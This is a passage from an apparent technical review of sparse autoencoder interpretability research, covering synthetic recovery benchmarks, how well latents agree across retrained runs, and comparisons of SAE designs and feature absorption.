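All these recovery results assume that the activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. Dorrell analyzes simple data that are not sparse, and shows that if one variable changes along a line and is above its minimum on more than half of the inputs, the optimal L1-trained dictionary splits it between two latents with opposite directions. This matches the opposite pairs of frequently active latents that other researchers had found in SAEs on Gemma 2, a family of open language models from Google.

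Dorrell also shows that widening such a dictionary does not produce a final list of features. Whenever an input activates two latents with different directions, adding a latent that points straight at that input gives the same reduction in the L1 penalty. With unlimited latents, the optimal dictionary has one for every ray along which data lie (ignoring points close enough to the centre to need none), so new data can always add new latents.

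Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when a trained network would produce sparse sums. They consider a classifier whose correct answers depend on hidden variables through one linear score per label. These scores may depend on only a limited number of independent combinations of the variables. If the network's representation has at least that many dimensions, then at the optimum, the part of the representation that affects the output is linear in the variables. If the variables are also sparse and the combinations satisfy the spark condition, the representation satisfies it too, so a sparse method can in principle recover every variable.

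With too few dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear, so modelling it as a linear sum is wrong. Zhou and Klindt tested this with eight independent combinations and representations of two to ten dimensions. Nonlinear encoders fitted better than linear ones below eight dimensions, and both were nearly perfect at eight or more. Language models may well have too few dimensions. Pythia-160M has 768 and assigns scores to about 50,000 tokens, and nobody has shown that the ideal values of those scores depend on 768 combinations or fewer. The theorem also describes the layer that feeds the output of a perfectly trained network, whereas most SAEs use activations from middle layers.

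## Synthetic data with known features

The theorems describe which dictionary would fit best under idealised conditions, but not how often ordinary training finds it. Researchers cannot check this on a language model because nobody knows its true features, so they make artificial activations from features they chose themselves.

The researcher chooses a set of feature directions, usually at random, and decides how often each feature occurs and how strong it is. Each artificial activation vector is the sum of the features active on that sample. The researcher trains an SAE on these sums alone, then compares its decoder directions with the original feature directions.

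There are several ways to score the comparison. Song and colleagues average the matched cosines as in PW-MCC, but with the true directions in place of the second dictionary, and call the result the ground-truth MCC, or GT-MCC. If the numbers of latents and true features differ, the average covers only as many pairs as the smaller set allows. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead count the true features that have a cosine above 0.8 with at least one latent.

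### Dictionaries of the right size

Song and colleagues' simplest test had 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active on each of 50,000 samples. The dictionaries also had 16 latents. TopK SAEs with $k$ set to the correct value of three reached a GT-MCC of 0.97, while standard SAEs, which use ReLU and an L1 penalty, reached 0.63.

The standard SAE's score of 0.63 is close to chance in so few dimensions. By a rough calculation, two unrelated sets of 16 random directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.6 after the best pairing, so the SAE may have recovered almost nothing.

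Song and colleagues trained five SAEs of each type from different seeds. Agreement between runs rose during training along with recovery of the known features, and the two ended at similar values. This is useful because researchers can measure agreement on a real network, where they cannot measure recovery.

In another test, with 40 features and eight active at a time, they varied $k$ from 2 to 16. Recovery was best at the true value of eight. It fell steeply at lower values, where the SAE has too few active latents to represent every feature present, and more gently at higher values.

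### Too many latents or too few

Agreement and recovery separate when the dictionary is the wrong size. Song and colleagues report these averages for TopK SAEs:

| True features | Latents | Recovery of the truth (GT-MCC) | Agreement between runs (PW-MCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With twice as many latents as features, each run finds nearly all the true directions, but the runs agree much less. Song and colleagues attribute this to "selection ambiguity", meaning that several latents can match the same feature well and each run distributes its spare latents differently.

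Suppose the true features are "blue" and "square", with perpendicular directions, and each dictionary has four latents. The first run learns three latents for "blue" and one for "square", and the second run learns the reverse. Every latent matches a true feature, so both runs have a GT-MCC of 1. But a one-to-one pairing between the runs can include only one "blue" match and one "square" match. This leaves the first run's two spare "blue" latents paired with the second run's two spare "square" latents, at a cosine similarity of 0, so the PW-MCC is only 0.5.

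The spare latents seem to be extra versions of true features. In a dictionary of 160 latents trained on 40 features, well over 40 latents closely matched a true feature. The scoring also contributes to the gap between GT-MCC and PW-MCC. With 80 features and 160 latents, GT-MCC averages over only 80 pairs, while PW-MCC averages over all 160, so poor spare latents would lower only PW-MCC.

When there are ten features for every latent, recovery and agreement both fall, and even the remaining recovery score of 0.75 overstates how much was recovered. Song and colleagues repeated this test in 20 dimensions and got 0.74 for recovery, where unrelated random directions would score roughly 0.65, and 0.62 for agreement, where they would score roughly 0.5. Chance recovery is higher than chance agreement because each latent can match any of 800 true features but only 80 latents in the other run.

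In a variation on this test, Song and colleagues divided the 800 features into clusters and drew the eight active features on each sample from a single cluster. With 100 clusters, each cluster has eight features, so all eight are always active together. If their strengths are independent and Gaussian, as in the basic design, the data determine the subspace that the eight features span but not their individual directions. Yet recovery was 0.75, about the same as without clusters, so a score of that size does not show that an SAE has found individual features.

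### Rare features

In language, a few things are very common and most are rare. To imitate this, Song and colleagues arranged 800 features in ten clusters of 80 and made the frequency of each cluster inversely proportional to its rank. They then trained dictionaries of 80 latents and counted how many latents matched features in each cluster. The counts roughly followed a power law:

$$D_i = N\,\frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}, \qquad \beta \approx 1.34$$

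Here $D_i$ is the number of latents for cluster $i$, $p_i$ is the cluster's frequency and $N$ is the size of the dictionary. Because $\beta$ is greater than 1, common clusters receive more than their proportional share. The most common cluster supplies 34 percent of the samples, and the formula gives it about 36 of the 80 latents, or 45 percent. The rarest supplies 3.4 percent of the samples and receives fewer than two latents for its 80 features. Training favours common features because the loss is averaged over samples, so a latent for a common feature reduces the error on more samples.

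Song and colleagues also built a much larger set of 400,000 features in 50,000 clusters, with a long tail of very rare ones. Latents that were active more often had closer matches in other runs, and this relationship grew stronger as the dictionary grew from 80 to 10,000 latents. Besides dictionary size, the training data limits which features any method can learn. With 100,000 training samples, about four-fifths of the clusters would be expected to appear less than once.

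### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

Korznikov and colleagues found poor recovery even when SAEs had as many latents as there were features. They placed 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per sample, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and a matching L0 of 20. They compared TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries, each trained to reconstruct the input on its own.

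When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200), although their explained variance was about 0.67. When the frequencies had a long tail, explained variance was about 0.71 for all four designs, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others recovered only 7 to 9 percent.

A large dictionary can reconstruct data well even when its directions are wrong, because there are so many to choose from. In 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with any given vector, so subtracting the vector's component along that direction removes about 12 percent of the squared length. An algorithm that repeated this step 20 times, choosing the closest direction each time, would leave only about a tenth of the original squared length. An explained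 variance of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that the directions are right.

The recovery figures for the long-tailed data give rare and common features equal weight. Korznikov and colleagues found that the SAEs recovered almost only the most common features. Under their frequency distribution, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all occurrences, and the most common 43 percent for nearly 99 percent. TopK's result is therefore much better if the aim is to describe typical inputs, but not if it is to find a rare but dangerous feature.

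TopK's success is hard to explain because the number of active features in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data varies from sample to sample, which should suit BatchTopK better. They attribute the success to TopK's strict limit on active latents, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. They found no similar advantage for TopK on real activations and regard the advantage as an artefact of the synthetic setup.

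### A larger and more realistic benchmark

Most of these tests treat features as independent. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard model with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, where features are correlated and occur with unequal frequencies. About two-thirds of them belong to parent-child hierarchies. The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

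They treat each latent as a detector for its closest true feature and compute an F1 score, which combines the share of the latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it detects. Matryoshka SAEs scored best, at about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.97. A simple linear readout can therefore recover information that the SAEs do not fully extract.

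Reconstruction again predicted the quality of the latents poorly. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed badly but had the best latents. SAEs that select latents one at a time by matching pursuit had the highest explained variance but poor recovery. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the explained variance of the matching pursuit SAEs rose while their recovery fell. They conclude that these SAEs reduce the error by using accidental overlaps between features. Nelson and colleagues had found that a similar step-by-step encoder made codes agree better, but they applied it to dictionaries that were already trained. A flexible encoder may therefore help to encode with a good dictionary but work poorly for learning one.

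Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark. For each true feature they took the cosine with the closest latent, and then averaged over features:

| Design | Explained variance, $k=20$ | Average cosine, $k=20$ | Explained variance, $k=100$ | Average cosine, $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
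| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka comes last here, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked it first for recovery. Korznikov and colleagues average their score over all true features, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average theirs over matched pairs, and the training settings may also differ. The ranking of designs is not settled, even when the true features are known. The ranking also matters beyond synthetic data, because *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses this benchmark to check whether the metrics researchers apply to real SAEs reflect true quality.

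### Features that share a plane

Runs can also disagree about features that are not rare, even when there are enough latents to represent them. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) built a set of 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had random directions, and the other 20 lay in a single two-dimensional subspace. Each sample was the sum of eight features, each with a strength of 1.

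They trained TopK SAEs from several seeds and counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run contained a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Latents for the 80 ordinary features reappeared in almost every run and closely matched the true features. Latents for the other 20 features reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but the subspaces they spanned were still more similar across runs than expected by chance.

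Gerasimov and colleagues interpret this to mean that the axes within the plane are arbitrary, so they differ between runs. They propose that the same mechanism makes latents unstable in real models, though they say the experiment does not prove it.

However, rotation within the plane cannot be the whole explanation. Four latents spread evenly around a plane give every direction in it a match above 0.7, whereas a single randomly oriented latent would produce the reappearance rate of a quarter. So either each run places very few latents in the plane, or many of the unstable latents point partly out of it.

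The data also still contain information about the individual directions. Gerasimov and colleagues took samples on which exactly one unstable latent was active and subtracted the contributions of all the other latents. Because every feature has a strength of 1, what remained should cluster around the true directions. Replacing the unstable latents with the cluster centres brought them much closer to those directions. The procedure requires knowing how many features lie in the plane, and the new directions did not improve explained variance after the encoder was retrained. Still, the result shows that a feature can be unstable across SAEs even when it is recoverable in principle.

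### Combined features and the choice of truth

An earlier toy experiment shows that whether an SAE counts as finding the true features depends on which features the researcher calls true. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) used two pairs of features, which could stand for two colours and two shapes. Every input had one colour and one shape. A tiny network stored each pair as opposite directions in a two-dimensional space, with the colours on one axis and the shapes on the other. Across a range of learning rates and penalty strengths, SAEs with an L1 penalty mostly learned the four diagonals, each a combination of one colour and one shape.

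In the first version, the colour and shape on each input always had equal strength, so every activation vector lay on a diagonal and no colour ever appeared by itself. Four features such as "blue square", with one active at a time, would generate exactly the same data, and the same dictionary would then count as a complete success. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that the combinations are probably the more natural description of these data.

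In the second version, the two strengths varied independently between 0 and 1, and the SAEs found the diagonals even more reliably. The L1 penalty is again lower on average for combined latents. For perpendicular directions of length 1 and strengths $a$ and $b$, the penalty is $a+b$ with the original features, which averages 1, and $\sqrt2\,\max(a,b)$ with the diagonals, which averages about 0.94.

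Anders and colleagues then let 75 percent of the inputs contain only one feature. The average loss is now about 0.63 for the original features and 0.77 for the diagonals, so the objective favours the original features. More SAEs found them than before, but some still learned combinations. Training caused these failures, whereas the objective caused those in the second version.

All these synthetic tests assume that activations are sums of fixed directions, so they cannot show whether a real network works that way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that nobody knows what number of features, strength of correlation or depth of hierarchy would be realistic. They present their benchmark as a minimum test, because an SAE that fails when its assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a language model. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder. That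 is plausible but not guaranteed, since added structure can also help. In the cluster experiment by Song and colleagues, agreement between runs rose from 0.62 to 0.67 as the number of clusters grew from 1 to 100.

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, recovered the true features from toy data and then applied the method to a small language model. The results differed so much that they planned to look for changes to the toy data that would close the gap. Such changes can make synthetic data behave more like a real network, but they cannot show why the network behaves as it does. For example, low agreement between runs on a language model could come from spare latents, missing latents, rare features or shared planes, since each of these reduces agreement.

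## Retraining the same dictionary from different random starts

Synthetic data can show why training runs might disagree, but measuring how much they disagree in practice requires retraining on a real network's activations. Researchers train an SAE several times on the same activations, changing only the seed (the number that fixes the random starting weights), and then match latents across the resulting dictionaries.

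How similar the latents are across seeds depends heavily on the type of SAE and how it is trained. In an early study, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on GPT-2 Small from two seeds and found that the two dictionaries contained similar latents.

### Latents that two runs share

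Paulo and Belrose (2025) found much less agreement in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of a feedforward block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired the latents one-to-one twice, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same counterpart in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

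Only 42 percent of the latents were shared. Nearest-neighbour matching gave almost the same figure, so the result does not depend on the matching method. The cosine similarities of the matched latents also formed two groups, one high and one low, so the exact threshold matters less. On Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model, two dictionaries of 131,072 latents shared 30 percent of their latents.

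Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M to test whether unmatched latents would have counterparts in additional runs. On average, about 35 percent of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. If every latent had the same independent 58 percent chance of going unmatched in each comparison, only about 1 percent would be unmatched in all eight. Some latents must therefore be much harder to reproduce than others.

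Many of the unshared latents were still interpretable. A language model wrote a description of each latent and used it to predict which of 200 text sequences activated the latent. The detection score, which is the share of correct predictions, averaged 0.72. Latents that appeared in more runs tended to score higher, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865. Its closest counterpart in the other run had a cosine of 0.10 and responded to characters embedded in longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this example for its contrast, but it shows that a single run can miss a latent with a clear description.

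Agreement fell when they used more latents or a larger $k$, and rose with longer training. They argue that feature absorption is not the main cause of the disagreement, because absorption gets worse with a smaller $k$ and with longer training, both of which improve agreement. They conclude that researchers should treat a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as a complete list of the features a model uses.

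A shared seed can hide this disagreement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope. Studies that match latents between Gemma Scope dictionaries may therefore overestimate how much the dictionaries agree. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this affected a study by Balagansky and colleagues, who matched latents between neighbouring layers.

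*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) suggests that sharing a random seed can have a large effect. Wang and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs on Pythia-70M, using different text for each SAE in a pair. With one of their designs, SAEs that started from the same seed had an average matched cosine of 0.8 despite the different data, and their latents were in nearly the same order. Wang and colleagues suspect that many of the latents late in the order had moved little from their random starting directions.

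### Stable and unstable latents

Gerasimov and colleagues measured reproducibility separately for each latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, using a billion tokens. The activations came from after layer 7 in the residual stream, the running total of layer outputs that a transformer passes from one layer to the next. For each latent in a reference SAE, they recorded the share of the other 95 runs in which it reappeared, again using a cosine threshold of 0.7.

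The average reappearance rate was about 0.75. A latent counts as stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 percent. About 52 percent of latents were stable and 10 percent were unstable. Most of the comparisons are between these two groups, so they leave out more than a third of the dictionary.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable latents contribute by setting some of each to zero. Unstable latents are active on 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents. Removing them still lowered explained variance only slightly, while removing stable ones lowered it much more. The effect on GPT-2's next-token predictions followed the same pattern. Both measures are averages over ordinary text, so a latent that matters a great deal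 on rare inputs would appear unimportant.

Unstable latents tend to respond to spelling and other surface patterns, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often respond to phrases, grammatical roles or topics, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Among latents with good descriptions, the word "substring" appears in the descriptions of 39 percent of unstable latents and 11 percent of stable ones. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, classified 100 descriptions as stable or unstable with 88 percent accuracy after seeing 100 labelled examples.

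Individual unstable latents seldom reappear, but as a group they occupy a similar part of activation space in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues measured effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of directions substantially uses. For sets of equal size, unstable latents had an effective rank of 59 to 65 percent of the 768 available dimensions, and stable latents about 80 percent. The main dimensions occupied by the unstable latents in one run also described the unstable latents in other runs well.

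They suggest that each run picks different axes within a shared region, as in their synthetic model. But the synthetic features shared a two-dimensional plane, while the shared region here has about 450 dimensions (59 percent of 768). Runs might agree on a region that large because the activations vary more in some directions than in others. The result is consistent with runs picking different axes, but it does not identify small groups of features whose axes could be chosen arbitrarily.

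As Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell and then levelled off near 8 percent. The share of stable latents kept rising, but more and more slowly.

SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing from text, served as a control. Almost none of their latents were stable and most were unstable, across a wide range of cosine thresholds. Descriptions distinguished the trained network from the random one less reliably, because latents from the random network could also have high detection scores. A latent's reappearance across runs is therefore stronger evidence that it reflects something the network has learned than a clear description is.

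Instability varies between networks and layers. With 16,384 latents, 22 percent were unstable at layer 4 of GPT-2 but 3 percent at layer 10. At layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the unstable share was 0.5 percent. Increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the unstable share at layer 4 of GPT-2 to 9 percent, but raised it at layer 7 of Pythia-160M from 6 to 47 percent. Small differences in these figures mean little, since Gerasimov and colleagues report the unstable share for their main setting as 8 percent in one table and 10 percent in another.

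### Whether TopK makes runs agree more

Song and colleagues are more optimistic about consistency and recommend TopK SAEs to achieve it. They trained seven types of SAE on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents, 500 million tokens and three seeds. They also trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B with two seeds. The table gives the PW-MCC, the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, for six of the types. One of the six, the Gated SAE, computes whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it activates.

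| SAE type | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.818 | 0.790 |
| BatchTopK | 0.766 | 0.740 |
| Gated | 0.737 | 0.703 |
| Matryoshka | 0.627 | 0.584 |
| JumpReLU | 0.495 | 0.741 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.474 | 0.572 |

Agreement also depended on how often a latent was active. In the TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M, the 127 rarest latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their counterparts, while the 33 most frequent averaged 0.96. Almost all the others fell into three bands between these small groups, where the average rose with frequency from 0.74 to 0.84 to 0.89.

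The other two studies rank the designs differently. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with L1 shared more latents between runs than TopK SAEs, and that ReLU's advantage over TopK persisted at equal sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same for ReLU in GPT-2. Their results, with 16,384 latents in every case, include HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$:

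| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
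| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

At similar sparsity, the ReLU SAE is much more stable than TopK but reconstructs the activations less well. Worse reconstruction does not fully explain its stability. The ReLU SAE can explain almost as much variance as the TopK SAE with 32 active latents, but it needs 91 active latents to do so. At those settings, 76 percent of the ReLU SAE's latents are stable, compared with 62 percent of TopK's. JumpReLU with 93 active latents explains as much variance as TopK with 80 and has about a third as many unstable latents.

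The choice of metric does not explain why Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking. PW-MCC averages all the cosines, while Gerasimov and colleagues count matches above 0.7. But if 81 percent of latents have a match of at least 0.7 in at least 95 percent of runs, the average nearest-neighbour cosine must be at least 0.54, which is higher than the 0.474 that Song and colleagues report for ReLU. Duplicate latents can make nearest-neighbour scores higher than one-to-one scores, but Paulo and Belrose used one-to-one matching and still found ReLU more stable.

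Tuning probably explains part of the difference. Song and colleagues selected the setting with the highest PW-MCC for each type of SAE, so they did not compare the types at equal sparsity or reconstruction quality. For TopK on Pythia-160M, the selected setting was $k = 20$, the smallest value they tried, and in the other two studies a small $k$ also made TopK more consistent. For ReLU, it was the largest penalty they tried, so a larger one might have scored higher. The limited range of penalties cannot fully explain ReLU's lower consistency, because on Gemma-2-2B the best penalty was in the middle of the range and ReLU still came last.

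Dead latents may matter more. They get little or no training, so there is no reason to expect them to match latents in another run, but PW-MCC counts them anyway. Song and colleagues report more dead latents in their ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs than in their TopK and Gated ones, and their histogram of matched cosines for ReLU peaks at zero. If live latents had an average cosine of 0.85 and dead ones 0, a dictionary with 44 percent dead latents would score about 0.47. Gerasimov and colleagues, by contrast, used an extra loss term that revives inactive latents. Their ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable latents, so very few can have been dead. Recomputing Song and colleagues' scores on live latents alone would test this explanation.

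Song and colleagues also attribute the 30 percent overlap to "Standard SAEs", their name for ReLU SAEs. This appears to be a mistake, because the figure most likely comes from TopK SAEs, the type that Song and colleagues recommend. Paulo and Belrose do not name the SAE type where they give the figure, but they contrast their own TopK SAEs with the ReLU SAEs of earlier work, and they found ReLU SAEs more stable.

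The evidence suggests that, at similar sparsity, ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty are more reproducible and TopK SAEs reconstruct better, as long as few of the ReLU latents are dead. Song and colleagues show that a very sparse TopK SAE can have high average agreement between runs, but not that TopK is more consistent in general.

### Predicting which latents will return

Training many SAEs to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict stability from a single run. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M from three seeds, and called a latent stable if it had a match of at least 0.7 in both other runs. After a billion tokens, 64 percent of latents were stable with $k = 64$ and 56 percent with $k = 128$, but only 3.4 percent with $k = 256$. Most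 latents at $k = 256$ were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16 percent were stable.

Their best single predictor of stability was crowding, the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They scored each predictor by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one, where 0.5 is chance. Crowding scored 0.816 and activation frequency 0.610. Combining six statistics from the same run raised the score to 0.869.

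Frequency may have scored low, despite the strong trend that Song and colleagues found, because Lim and colleagues excluded rare latents. They dropped any latent that was active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million. The two bands where Song and colleagues found the weakest agreement lie below that level. Frequency may therefore matter mostly for very rare latents.

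Latents in crowded regions were more likely to reappear when the dictionary was retrained from a different random start. This surprised Lim and colleagues, who had expected every run to find the same isolated directions but divide up crowded regions differently.

A crowded latent has many neighbours, so another run could easily contain a close match by accident. Lim and colleagues tested for this by comparing activations. Matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. In the most crowded tenth of the dictionary, the correlation between matched latents was higher, at 0.95. The matches therefore seem to be the same latents, not other directions from the same region.

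Unstable latents could still share the region that Gerasimov and colleagues describe. Stable latents could form many tight clusters spread over most of the space, while unstable latents lie further apart within a smaller part of it. The activation test covers only stable latents, so it does not show why unstable ones do not reappear when the dictionary is retrained.

The predictor also worked on other networks. Trained on Pythia-70M, it scored 0.819 on Pythia-410M, close to the 0.831 scored by a predictor trained on Pythia-410M's own labels. On GPT-2 it scored 0.414, worse than chance, but 0.772 after the researchers rescaled the six statistics to GPT-2's ranges. Researchers could use it to flag doubtful latents in a single dictionary, but they would need several runs to check those latents.

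Lim and colleagues point out that all their runs used the same data order, which probably makes the dictionaries easier to match. Paulo and Belrose also kept the order fixed, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. All three sets of figures therefore measure the effect of the starting weights alone, and runs that also varied the order might agree less.

### How much training data the latents need

An SAE can learn to reconstruct activations well before its latents settle. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was often close to the reference even with the smaller amounts. To compare latents, they used the same strict rule for sharing as Paulo and Belrose. These are the shares for Gemma-2-2B:

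| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The smallest BatchTopK SAE bore some resemblance to its reference. The encoder and decoder matchings chose the same counterpart for 67 percent of its latents, but most of these pairs had cosines below 0.7. Latents in such weak pairs can have quite different descriptions. In one ReLU example with cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, a latent for medical words was paired with one for mathematical expressions, code and formatting symbols.

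It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from more data. Ghosh and colleagues say they fixed the number of training steps, but also that they used each selected activation only once. At 2,048 activations per batch, 5 million tokens would fill about 2,400 batches, compared with about 244,000 for the reference. If the smaller runs had fewer steps, some of the improvement would come from longer training.

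The compared SAEs may also have started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely with independent starts. If they did start from the same weights, the table shows how closely SAEs trained on less data approach the reference from that shared start, and independent runs could agree less. Either way, good reconstruction after a short run does not mean that the individual latents have settled.

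### Making runs agree

The simplest ways to reduce the share of unstable latents are to use a smaller $k$, an L1 penalty or HierarchicalTopK, but all of these lower explained variance in the GPT-2 results. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried giving more weight to reconstruction errors along directions in which the activations vary little, which ordinary training mostly neglects because they contribute little to the total error. This could also reduce the share of unstable latents, but it made explained variance much worse.

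*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) restricts where decoder directions can lie, whereas an ordinary SAE allows them anywhere in activation space. Each direction must be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, which keeps it inside the convex hull of the data. On vision models, Fel and colleagues found that small changes to the training data could greatly alter an ordinary SAE's dictionary. Older dictionary-learning methods were more stable but reconstructed less well, and the archetypal restriction made SAEs more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues tried the restriction on text activations but could not get competitive reconstruction.

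Wang and colleagues instead train the latents to have a fixed order. Their ordered SAE extends the Matryoshka design from a few nested dictionaries to one for every latent. The first latent has to be useful alone, the first two have to be useful together, and so on, so training tends to put the most useful latents first.

On synthetic data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, the average matched cosine between runs was 0.572 for ordinary SAEs and 0.664 for ordered ones. The difference was much larger for the average cosine with the true features, which was 0.479 for ordinary SAEs and 0.814 for ordered ones.

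The gains were smaller on real networks. On Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 latents, different runs of the ordered SAE put matching latents in similar positions, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8. Its early latents agreed better across runs than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but its later ones agreed worse, and agreement over the whole dictionary was lower. Reconstruction was also slightly worse, and training took more compute. The consistent order makes dictionaries easier to compare, but it does not itself mean that more latents reappear, since one-to-one matching already ignores order.

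The best results came from pooling latents across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the decoder directions from several SAEs and kept one from each group of close matches. They built a new dictionary from the 16,384 directions that reappeared most often and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly the same amount of variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. A modest number of source SAEs was enough for most of this gain.

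They also compared the pooled dictionary with an ordinary one on four tests from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE evaluations:

| Test | Ordinary | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a known concept with one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a misleading correlation | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Changing one class without affecting others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

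Pooled latents were slightly easier to describe and use as concept detectors, but slightly worse for making targeted changes to what a classifier relies on. The main drawback of pooling is having to train several SAEs to obtain one. Pooling also selects directions because they reappear, so its higher stability is partly built in and does not show that the discarded directions were meaningless. During final training, some selected latents moved towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that less stable directions can still help with reconstruction.

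## Comparing dictionaries of different sizes and training data

Researchers choose a dictionary's size and training text, and both affect which latents appear. Retraining from a new seed doesn't reveal these effects because it keeps both fixed. As a dictionary grows, some broad latents split into narrower ones, and others stop responding to part of what they used to cover, so a larger dictionary doesn't simply add new latents to those of a smaller one.

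### Splitting and absorption

Spelling is a convenient test case because anyone can check which letter a word starts with. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that indicate a token's first letter, mainly in the Gemma Scope dictionaries. For comparison, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier that works directly on the activation vector) for each letter.

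Chanin and colleagues found an example of feature splitting in one dictionary, where one latent for the letter L was active on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". The two latents together cover the letter and are easy to identify, so the researchers do not consider this kind of splitting a serious problem. To detect it, they train a classifier on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a split.

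Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another dictionary, a latent with an F1 score of 0.81 seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", although the language model could spell that word and the probe classified it correctly. A latent that responds to variants of "short" was active instead.

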